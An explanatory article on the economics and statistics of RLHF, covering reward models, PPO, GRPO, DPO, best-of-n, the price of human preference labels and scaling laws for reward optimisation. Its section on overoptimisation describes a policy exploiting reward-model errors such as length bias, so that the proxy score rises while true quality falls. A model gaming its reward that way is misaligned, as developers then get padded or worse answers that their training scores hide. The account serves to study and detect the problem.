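# Reward model size, policy size and the cost of human preference annotation

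## What are a policy and a reward model, and why use both?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. After its initial training on large amounts of text, it can continue a passage fluently but makes a poor assistant, and RLHF changes which responses it tends to give. RLHF uses two models. The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action, and here the actions are responses to a prompt. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like the response.

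ChatGPT made the method famous at the end of 2022, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had described it some months earlier in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. They then collected human rankings of model responses to 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used 31,000 prompts to train the policy against that reward model. Annotators preferred the responses of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) Annotators who had supplied no training data preferred the new models at about the same rate, so the improvement was not limited to matching the tastes of the people who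 had labelled the data.

Training recipes have since added stages. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one of several, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. Any reinforcement learning stage still needs a score for each response.

Having people score every response during reinforcement learning is impractical. The policy repeatedly generates responses, something scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt as normal for rejection sampling, a simple relative of RLHF. Thirty responses to each of the 31,000 prompts would make 930,000 responses in one pass, and Ouyang's team had about 40 contractors. The responses also change as the policy changes, so older labels may describe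 text that the policy no longer produces. With a reward model, people judge a limited sample and the model learns to predict their choices. It can then score any response in a single run.

### One prompt, from comparison to update

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of RLHF from a statistical perspective (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person chose GPT-4's answer. That choice is one comparison, a label marking which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

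To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model that already follows instructions and replace the output layer, which picks the next token, with a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number, the score. The reward model scores each of the two answers separately. Training raises the score of the Ramaphosa answer relative to that of the Zuma answer, and does the same for every other pair in the dataset.

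The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

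loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. The gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability that the model assigned to the wrong ordering, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly change the model.

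The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the result, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that their contractors' written answers averaged 0.

The formula also allows for disagreement between people. Ouyang's training annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Pairs vary in difficulty, but if all were equally hard, that rate would mean that each annotator picks the generally favoured response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.6. The project's reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6%. Much of the remaining error is probably noise in the labels, which no reward model could predict.

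Annotators in that project ranked between 4 and 9 responses at a time, and a ranking of 9 yields 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs as though they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting. Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking therefore carry much less information than 36 comparisons on separate prompts.

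Once the reward model is trained, people no longer need to judge each response. The policy generates new responses, mostly to prompts that no annotator has seen, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser raises the probability of the tokens in the higher-scoring ones. Developers can later collect comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process. Ouyang's team did some of this, although most of their comparisons came from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

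### The training objective, PPO and GRPO

If the only goal were a high score, the policy could drift a long way from normal language in search of whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting point:

maximise: average reward r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ (the reference) is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training, y is a response drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses that π generates, and it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. A response that has become four times as likely as it was at the start contributes log 4, or about 1.4.

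Lambert and Liu's group both show that the best possible policy π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Take two responses that the reference generates equally often, with scores that differ by 1. At β = 1, this policy generates the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A weak penalty turns a modest difference in score into near certainty, even when the difference is a mistake of the reward model.

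The classic algorithm for approaching this solution is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It limits each update by ignoring any further gain once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction in the favoured direction. It also uses a value model, which predicts at each token what reward the finished response will get. The difference between the reward that arrives and the one predicted, called the advantage, tells the optimiser whether a response did better or worse than expected. PPO keeps four models in memory:

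| Model | Role | Does this stage change it? | Does GRPO keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates the responses | Yes | Yes |
| Reference copy | Anchors the KL penalty | No | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | No | Yes |
| Value model | Predicts the score at each token | Yes | No |

Each of these models can have billions of parameters, so a larger reward model directly makes training more expensive. It can also mean a larger value model. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, started their value model from the reward model, so the two were the same size.

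Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops the value model. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score replaces the value model's prediction. Suppose four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 1 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.71 gives advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The optimiser makes the top response more likely and the bottom one less likely, while the zero advantages give no push to the other two. GRPO saves memory, but as Lambert notes, developers often run it with far more responses per prompt than PPO, and every response needs a score. Where a program can grade the responses, GRPO doesn't need a reward model either. Many developers of reasoning models also switch off the KL penalty, which removes the need for a reference copy.

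### Best-of-n and direct preference optimisation

A reward model can improve responses without any change to the policy. In best-of-n, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The selection still produces a new distribution over responses, and its distance from the original has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

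Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given one. For a single random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n responses, u has density n · u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection changes the response's probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over best-of-n responses, or log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This formula assumes that no two responses tie, and ties make the true value smaller.

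With natural logarithms, the best of 4 is at a distance of 0.64 from the original policy, the best of 16 at 1.84, and the best of 1,000 at 5.9. Compute grows in proportion to n while the distance grows with its logarithm, so best-of-n needs a lot of compute to move far from the original policy. The formula doesn't include the reward model, so two reward models of different sizes, given the same n and the same policy, select at the same distance from the original policy. This makes best-of-n convenient for comparing them.

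Direct preference optimisation (DPO) still trains the policy but doesn't use a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the ideal policy above for the reward gives r(y) as β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so this term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving a loss on the policy's own probabilities. Developers can minimise this loss on a fixed file of comparisons without scoring new responses. Lambert reports that DPO has tended to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. One proposed reason is that the responses in the file come from earlier or different models. Online DPO addresses this by sampling new pairs from the current policy during training. These pairs have no labels, so the method again needs a reward model or a judge, which is a language model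 that compares or scores responses.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimisation

The proxy reward is the score that the policy trains on. The gold reward is the reference score, such as fresh human judgements, that represents what developers want. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert points out that the two are mismatched from the outset, because developers train a reward model to classify comparisons correctly but want to use it to train a good policy.

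In the South African example, the chosen answer named the right president, but it was also much longer than the rejected one and more careful in tone. That single comparison doesn't show which of these features led the annotator to choose it. If annotators across the whole dataset tend to prefer longer answers, length alone will raise the reward model's score, and training will lengthen the policy's responses whether or not the extra sentences help anyone. This length bias is a well-known problem in RLHF.

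Optimisation makes such errors worse than they look on a test set. The highest-scoring response out of many is likely to be good, but also likely to be one that the reward model overrates, and stronger selection makes both more likely. Meanwhile, the policy's responses become less like the text that annotators compared, so the reward model's training data is less and less relevant to them. The proxy reward and the gold reward usually rise together at first. Overoptimisation is training past the point where the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward still rises. The KL penalty is meant to delay that point, and the size of the reward model affects how soon it comes. A developer can't detect overoptimisation from the training score alone, and has to check the policy against fresh human comparisons or some other measure outside the training loop.

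## What does human preference annotation cost, and what does more of it buy?

As of 2026, Lambert estimates that, to an order of magnitude, one human comparison costs around $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent. Developers rarely publish what they pay, so the other evidence comes from hourly wages, a few press reports and one unusually well-documented project.

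### Wages, length and the vendor's share

If a conversation and its two candidate replies total 950 words, an annotator reading 240 words a minute needs about four minutes to read them, before checking any facts. The cost of that time depends on who the annotator is. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on pay for training AI models, lists rates from Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data. The highest rate below comes from recruiters' advertisements for attorneys, described in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

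| Annotator | Pay per hour | Pay for a four-minute comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | $0.80–1.67 |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | $2.07 |
| Lawyer on Mercor | $60–150 | $4–10 |
| Doctor on Mercor | $110–250 | $7.33–16.67 |
| Attorney, highest advertised rate | $400 | $26.67 |

The calculated figures in the last column roughly match Lambert's range. The hourly rates call for some caution because Mercor, which wants applicants, advertised or compiled all but the last of them. Dagens PS also cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle on a firm that promised €26 an hour or more for labelling in Swedish, while workers in the trade described pay as low as €3. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. That makes each label cheaper, but probably makes annotators less careful.

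The client pays more than the annotator's wage. Having three people judge each pair, so that their answers can be checked against one another, triples the labour cost. The vendor also takes a share. Mercor says it pays contractors over $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year, and that its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026. On those figures, it keeps about 27% of what clients pay. With that share, a comparison that earns an average trainer $2.07 would cost the client about $2.80, or $8.50 with three annotators.

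Discarded labels raise the cost further. In Lambert's account, a small contract of about $500,000 runs for six weeks, with a delivery each week. At $1 to $10 a comparison, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 labels. The buyer expects to discard much of the early work, done while the two sides are still settling the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If a third of the labels are discarded, each usable label costs $3 instead of $2. Vendors also book annotators for mathematics and code weeks ahead, so a team whose model isn't ready may have to collect comparisons of responses it no longer cares about. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

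Totals for whole laboratories are less certain. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, cites *Time* magazine for the figure that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-made training data, of which comparisons are only a part. Lu writes for a recruiting firm. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor's $4 million a day goes to 30,000 contractors. That is about $133 each, or a little over an hour's work at the average hourly rate of $111 that Mercor gives, so most of them are evidently not working full days.

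Much of this money now pays for work other than comparisons. Fortune (2024) reported that companies' use of doctors, lawyers and scientists as labellers was driving up costs. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote example prompts, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. According to the article, AI companies have spent billions of dollars in total on such criteria. Dividing a laboratory's spending by the price of a comparison therefore won't show how many comparisons it bought.

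### Llama 2: 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches

The best-documented large case of annotation volume is still Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. The paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives batch-by-batch figures that are hard to find for any later model. The case is now old, and developers have since handed part of the annotation work to AI judges.

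Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, as the company took on more annotators and the existing ones got faster. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two replies, and rated the chosen reply as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The replies came from different versions of the model at different sampling settings to make them less alike. Some annotators judged helpfulness and others safety, under separate guidelines, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each.

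The grades set a margin that was subtracted from r(chosen) − r(rejected) in the training loss. The margin was largest for "significantly better" and zero for the lowest grade, so the reward model had to score the two responses further apart when the preference was clearer. With this change, average accuracy on the helpfulness test set rose only slightly, from 62.5% to about 63%.

Fresh labels mattered more because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the policy's responses change. The team therefore gathered new comparisons on the latest policy before each round of tuning, and went through five RLHF versions this way. A developer who follows this scheme can't buy all the labels at the start, because the responses that need labelling don't exist yet.

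Each label also became more expensive to produce and less informative. A conversation with both replies averaged about 700 tokens in the first batch and nearly 1,270 (roughly 950 words) in the last, partly because Meta asked for longer conversations. The share of pairs given the lowest preference grade rose sharply because annotators were now choosing between two good answers.

At $1 a label, Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons would cost $1.4 million, and at $10 they would cost $14.2 million. Meta didn't publish what it paid, so these estimates use 2026 prices. Pretraining the whole Llama 2 family took 3.3 million GPU-hours, which would cost $6.6 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The comparisons might therefore have cost between about a fifth and about twice as much as the pretraining compute.

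### Disagreement between annotators

Annotator agreement limits a reward model's measured accuracy on a test set of human labels. For each pair of responses, let d be the share of annotators who favour the more popular response minus the share who favour the other. Two random annotators agree with probability (1 + d²)/2. A reward model achieves the highest expected accuracy by always picking the more popular response, which matches a random annotator's label with probability (1 + d)/2.

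Ouyang's training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, so the average of d² is 0.452. The average of d is then between 0.452 and its square root, 0.672, which puts the highest possible accuracy between 72.6% and 83.6%. The upper figure is the earlier estimate, which assumes all pairs are equally hard. The lower one applies if annotators are unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Ouyang's reward models reached 72.4%, so they could have improved by at most about 11 points, and possibly by almost nothing. For summaries, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) quotes an agreement rate of 76% from earlier work, which by the same reasoning gives a highest possible accuracy between 76% and 86%.

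Meta measured agreement with a different statistic, Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. Three people rated each pair on a seven-point scale in the final evaluations of Llama 2, and AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lowest when the two models being compared were about equally good. The accuracy of the reward models followed the same pattern:

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness reward model on helpfulness pairs | Safety reward model on safety pairs |
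|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

An average accuracy of 63% looks poor for a project of this size, since guessing gives 50%. Much of the shortfall comes from pairs that annotators could barely tell apart. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different pairs matters most for improving the policy, which seems right, because misranking two nearly equal responses does little harm.

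Collecting more labels can average out noise in the training labels. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A, but 30% of labels are then reversed by mistake. 62% of labels still favor A, so the reward model can still learn the right order, but A's margin above 50% has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 12. The number of labels needed to detect a margin grows with the inverse square of its size, so this much noise requires at least six times as many labels for the same certainty.

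Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the training labels in four public preference datasets. Their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the dataset and the base model. The noise mostly pushed the predicted probabilities towards 50% and seldom changed which response scored higher. Accuracy measures only that ranking, so it does not reflect part of the damage. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between the two scores, which noisy labels shrink.

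Lambert describes human labels as high-noise and low-bias, meaning that individual errors are common but tend not to point the same way. This is the main statistical argument for buying more labels, because such errors average out. More labels won't correct errors that annotators share, such as a general preference for longer answers, and the reward model will learn those errors more precisely.

### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

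A more accurate reward model is only useful if it leads to a better policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much gold reward a given number of comparisons can buy. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues had shown that the gold reward first rises with the square root of the policy's KL divergence and later stalls or falls, but had not produced a clean rule for the amount of data. In rough form, the new law is:

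gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget (how far the policy may move from its starting point) and the logarithm is natural. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit.

The derivation uses a simplified model with a large set of possible responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy picks among suitable responses without regard to reward, so its expected reward is the average. The bound on the improvement Δ over that average comes from two separate arguments.

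The KL argument asks how far a policy must move to raise the average of a normally distributed reward. A standard inequality from information theory gives, for any positive number t:

t · Δ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the t that minimizes the right-hand side gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K), so the bound on the gain Δ doubles only when the divergence K quadruples. This holds even for a policy optimized directly against the gold reward.

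The data argument counts how many responses the labels can tell the developer about. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt at hand. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields only the average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws. The expected maximum of N such draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N), because very high values are so rare in a normal distribution. Both limits hold at once:

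Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also prove that one method comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when M and K are large. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses once, then picks the top-ranked response that suits the prompt. With noisy labels, it ranks responses by their share of wins, and the result has the same form.

The consequences for a budget are severe. The table takes the rough form of the law, assumes that the KL budget is large enough not to matter, and uses Lambert's $1 to $10 per label:

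| Comparisons | √log M | Gain over the row above | Cost of the extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | – | – |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 15% | $9,000–90,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 12% | $90,000–900,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 10% | $0.9–9 million |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds about 12%, and the next tenfold increase costs ten times as much and adds less. Including p changes these percentages. If only 1% of responses suit a given prompt, the full formula gives a 20% rise from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons, because each prompt starts with far less relevant data. Extra labels are therefore worth more when existing ones carry over poorly from one prompt to another.

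### The experiment behind the law

To test the law, Aouad's team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators to supply the gold reward. They had a 4-billion-parameter policy write 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, then paired the responses to each prompt to get 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

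For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is good evidence against gains growing in proportion to the data or its square root. The evidence for the exact shape is weaker. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish it from the √log M curve. For the larger proxies, with noiseless labels, the test favoured √log M. The difference matters to a buyer because, under a log M law, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would add 25%. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the experiment supports the flattening shape more strongly than any particular percentage.

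With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fit of the √log M curve dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%, below the 97% to 99% reported in the abstract. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better than √log M. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise before the law appears clearly.

The experiment used no human labels. Instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, the team reweighted existing responses as an ideal KL-penalised policy would. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore combines the benefit of more comparisons with that of more varied prompts. A developer who bought more labels on the same prompts might well gain less.

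### Setting the KL budget

The law also implies that K, which sets how hard to optimise, should grow in step with log(pM). If K is smaller than this, the policy doesn't use all the information the developer paid for. Beyond this point, the comparisons can't support the extra optimisation, and the formula flattens. The gold reward may fall instead, because the formula is an upper limit and a trained reward model has further errors.

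Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule can't give K itself, but it does give the change in K as comparisons are added. Whatever p is, ten times as many comparisons justify a KL budget larger by log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n, where K is close to log n − 1 when n is large, this means ten times as many candidates. A developer who found the best n for 10,000 comparisons by trial could reasonably start the search at ten times that n after collecting 100,000. In reinforcement learning, the developer could use the larger budget by weakening the KL penalty or training for longer.

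### Fresh and relevant labels

Llama 2's results look more encouraging for those buying data. Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on more and more preference comparisons, and accuracy was still rising when data collection ended. They took this as a sign that more annotation would help further.

The two findings are compatible because a curve in √log M never becomes completely flat, and because a reward model's accuracy is a different measure from the reward of the policy trained on it. A deeper reason is probably that Meta's process didn't match the conditions of the proof. The proof assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to label without knowing anything about their rewards, and it measures the gain from one fixed starting policy. Each of Meta's batches contained responses from a policy that earlier batches had already improved, so new labels could distinguish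 among better responses than the first annotators saw. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive collection to future work, so the law is best read as a limit on what a developer gains from adding labels to a single round.

The choice of comparisons a developer buys can matter more than their number. Shen and colleagues trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on different-sized subsets of four datasets, which ranged from about 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose with the number of comparisons, but at very different rates across datasets. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, had the highest average gain, adding 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling. The larger models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones.

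On RewardBench, a public test that covers chat, reasoning and safety, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. At $1 a label, the two sets would cost $10,000 and $140,000. A better match between the data and the task is a likelier explanation than the similarity of responses within pairs, although HH-RLHF has many more pairs in which the two responses are nearly alike. Training only on dissimilar pairs, with the number of pairs held fixed, most clearly helped the 350-million-parameter model and hardly changed models of a billion parameters or more.

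Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a preference dataset report how much training on the full dataset improves results over training on a random 10% to 25% of it. A developer can run the same check during an annotation contract by comparing the results of training on a quarter of the labels delivered so far with the results of training on all of them. If the difference is small, the remaining money is probably better spent on comparisons of the latest policy's responses, or on tasks that the existing labels don't cover.

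## Why is judging a response cheaper than writing one, and when is it not?

Judging a response can take less computing time, search, training data or human effort than writing one. People who argue for reward models often treat these savings as one, but judging may save one of these resources without saving the others. For example, a reward model can read a 1,000-token proof far faster than a policy of the same size can write it, even if the reward model's score is no better than a guess.

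### Computing time

A language model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. This estimate leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, which adds operations as the text gets longer. By this estimate, reading a token takes as much computation as writing one. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 trillion operations to write a 1,000-token response and about the same number to score it.

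Writing a response takes much longer than judging it. To write 1,000 tokens, a policy has to run 1,000 times in a row, because it can't start on a token until it has chosen the one before. A reward model has the whole response from the start. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, allows parallel computation over a text, as Liu, Shi and Sun note, so the reward model needs only one run.

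Each run of the model has to load its parameters from memory, 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. On a chip that reads 2 terabytes and performs 300 trillion operations a second, the load takes 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.05 milliseconds. A policy writing one response at a time therefore leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time.

| 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 tokens | Runs in sequence | Time per response |
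|---|---|---|
| Writing one response alone | 1,000 | 7 seconds |
| Writing 150 responses together | 1,000, shared by all 150 | 0.18 seconds |
| Scoring a response | 1 | 0.05 seconds |

Writing many responses together narrows the gap between writing and scoring, because one load of the parameters serves the whole batch. Writing is still slower, because the policy also stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens and reads them back at every step. In a model shaped like LLaMA 7B, these results take up about half a gigabyte per finished response. In a batch of 150, the policy reads an average of 39 extra gigabytes at each step, so writing takes nearly four times as long as scoring. These idealised figures ignore the prompt and assume enough memory for the batch. On the same assumptions, a reward model about four times the size of the policy would take as long to score the responses as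 the policy took to write them.

The saving also depends on how the judge works. A judge that reasons in text before giving a verdict also has to write tokens one by one. A judge that compares responses in pairs may read each one many times. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 comparisons, and the judge reads each response 15 times. At 0.05 seconds a reading, that comes to about 0.7 seconds per response, or four times as long as the policy took to write it in the large batch.

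### Search

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. To check a proposed route through 20 points, a program confirms that each point appears once and that the network contains all 20 links in the route. A brute-force search might have to try 19!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, which would take nearly two years at a billion routes a second. Better algorithms take around n² · 2ⁿ steps for n points. At the same speed, that is less than a second for 20 points but more than 100,000 years for 60, while checking a route through 60 points still takes almost no time.

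NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that NP includes problems no program can solve quickly, but nobody has proved it.

Anyone with a checker can turn it into a generator by proposing candidates until one passes. If each proposal is correct with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average:

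average cost of a correct answer = (cost of writing + cost of checking) / p

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of being correct, finding a correct response takes 100 attempts on average, and a 99% chance of finding one takes 459. For a network of 20 points with a single Hamiltonian cycle, a random ordering of the points is correct with probability 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so this search would be impractical even if checking took no compute. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls a policy an efficient generator if p shrinks no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of the prompt's length. The number of attempts then stays manageable as problems get larger.

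Best-of-n is this kind of search with a fixed number of attempts and a reward model as the checker. Unlike the route-checking program, a reward model makes mistakes. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones:

| Share of the policy's answers that are correct | Share of passing answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

A checker that works very well for a strong policy can be nearly useless for a weak one. Search helps most when the policy rarely produces a correct answer, but then even a few wrong answers that the checker passes can outnumber the correct ones.

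### Training data

A rule for scoring responses may also take fewer examples to learn than a rule for producing them. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why RLHF usually does better in practice than training the policy directly on human comparisons, even though a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and responses sampled from the policy add none. They proved that the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring rules and training finds the exact optimum.

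To find out why, the team trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise text. They used DPO throughout so that a difference in algorithm couldn't explain the results. They trained one version directly on the comparisons and the other with online DPO, in which a reward model trained on the same comparisons picked the best and worst of 25 new summaries per prompt. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the online version's summaries more often. Its win rate stayed roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher as the team trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples alone explain the gain.

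Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that good scoring rules are simpler than good policies, and that neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples. In their maze example, a reward model learns which routes are good from comparisons in which routes that reach the exit without passing through a wall are preferred to any others. A policy has to learn which way to turn at every square.

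The same difference appears in the mathematics. In a simplified version of the RLHF objective, with β = 1 and no reference policy, the ideal policy gives a high probability to a next token if this quantity is large:

Q(next token) = log of the sum of e^(r(y)) over every response y that begins with the text so far plus that token

A reward model has to estimate r for finished responses, while a policy has to estimate the effect of this enormous sum at every token. Reinforcement learning trains the policy from the reward, so the reward model only has to learn the simpler rule from the comparisons.

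If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where scoring a response is as complex as writing one. The team built two such tasks. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan, and the gain in win rate fell to at most about 1 percentage point. The gain vanished in the other, where the reward counted how many words of a person's reference summary appeared, in order, in the model's summary. Scoring well on that measure requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it out.

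These results fit the explanation, but two-word summaries also differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as how much room they leave for improvement. The experiments used small models on one kind of task, and Swamy's team says only that it found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others it considered.

### Verifying without generating

DPO lets us separate learning to verify from learning to generate, because a policy trained with it can also act as a reward model, known as an implicit reward model, with the β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from earlier as its score. An implicit reward model tends to rank responses less accurately than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, which Swamy attributes to it having to learn a more complex object.

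Razin and colleagues tested a related idea, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to generate correct answers as well as recognise them. They trained models with about a billion parameters on pairs of routes through networks, where the chosen route was a Hamiltonian cycle and the rejected one wasn't. On new pairs, the implicit reward models ranked the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for ordinary reward models. But the implicit models didn't produce a single correct Hamiltonian cycle when asked to write one, even for networks in the training data.

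This is possible because the score depends on a ratio of probabilities. Razin's team proved that a policy can score every correct answer at least δ higher than any wrong one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7. A policy that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer could then rank answers perfectly and still have less than a three-in-a-billion chance of writing one.

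The result weakens the claim that an implicit reward model ranks responses badly because generation is hard. Razin's team found that these models rely more on the particular words in a response, so they often lose accuracy on paraphrased or translated responses. The result doesn't weaken the broader claim that verification can be easier to learn, since the same network learned to recognise cycles without learning to write them. A developer with such a model would still have to run the search for a cycle.

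### Human effort

Liu, Shi and Sun write that in many cases people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. They don't measure the difference, but a rough calculation supports them. At the reading speed used earlier, reading two 400-word answers takes a little over three minutes, while typing one at 40 words a minute takes ten, before any research or revision. Comparing can also take less skill, because a reader may be able to tell which of two short stories is better without being able to write either.

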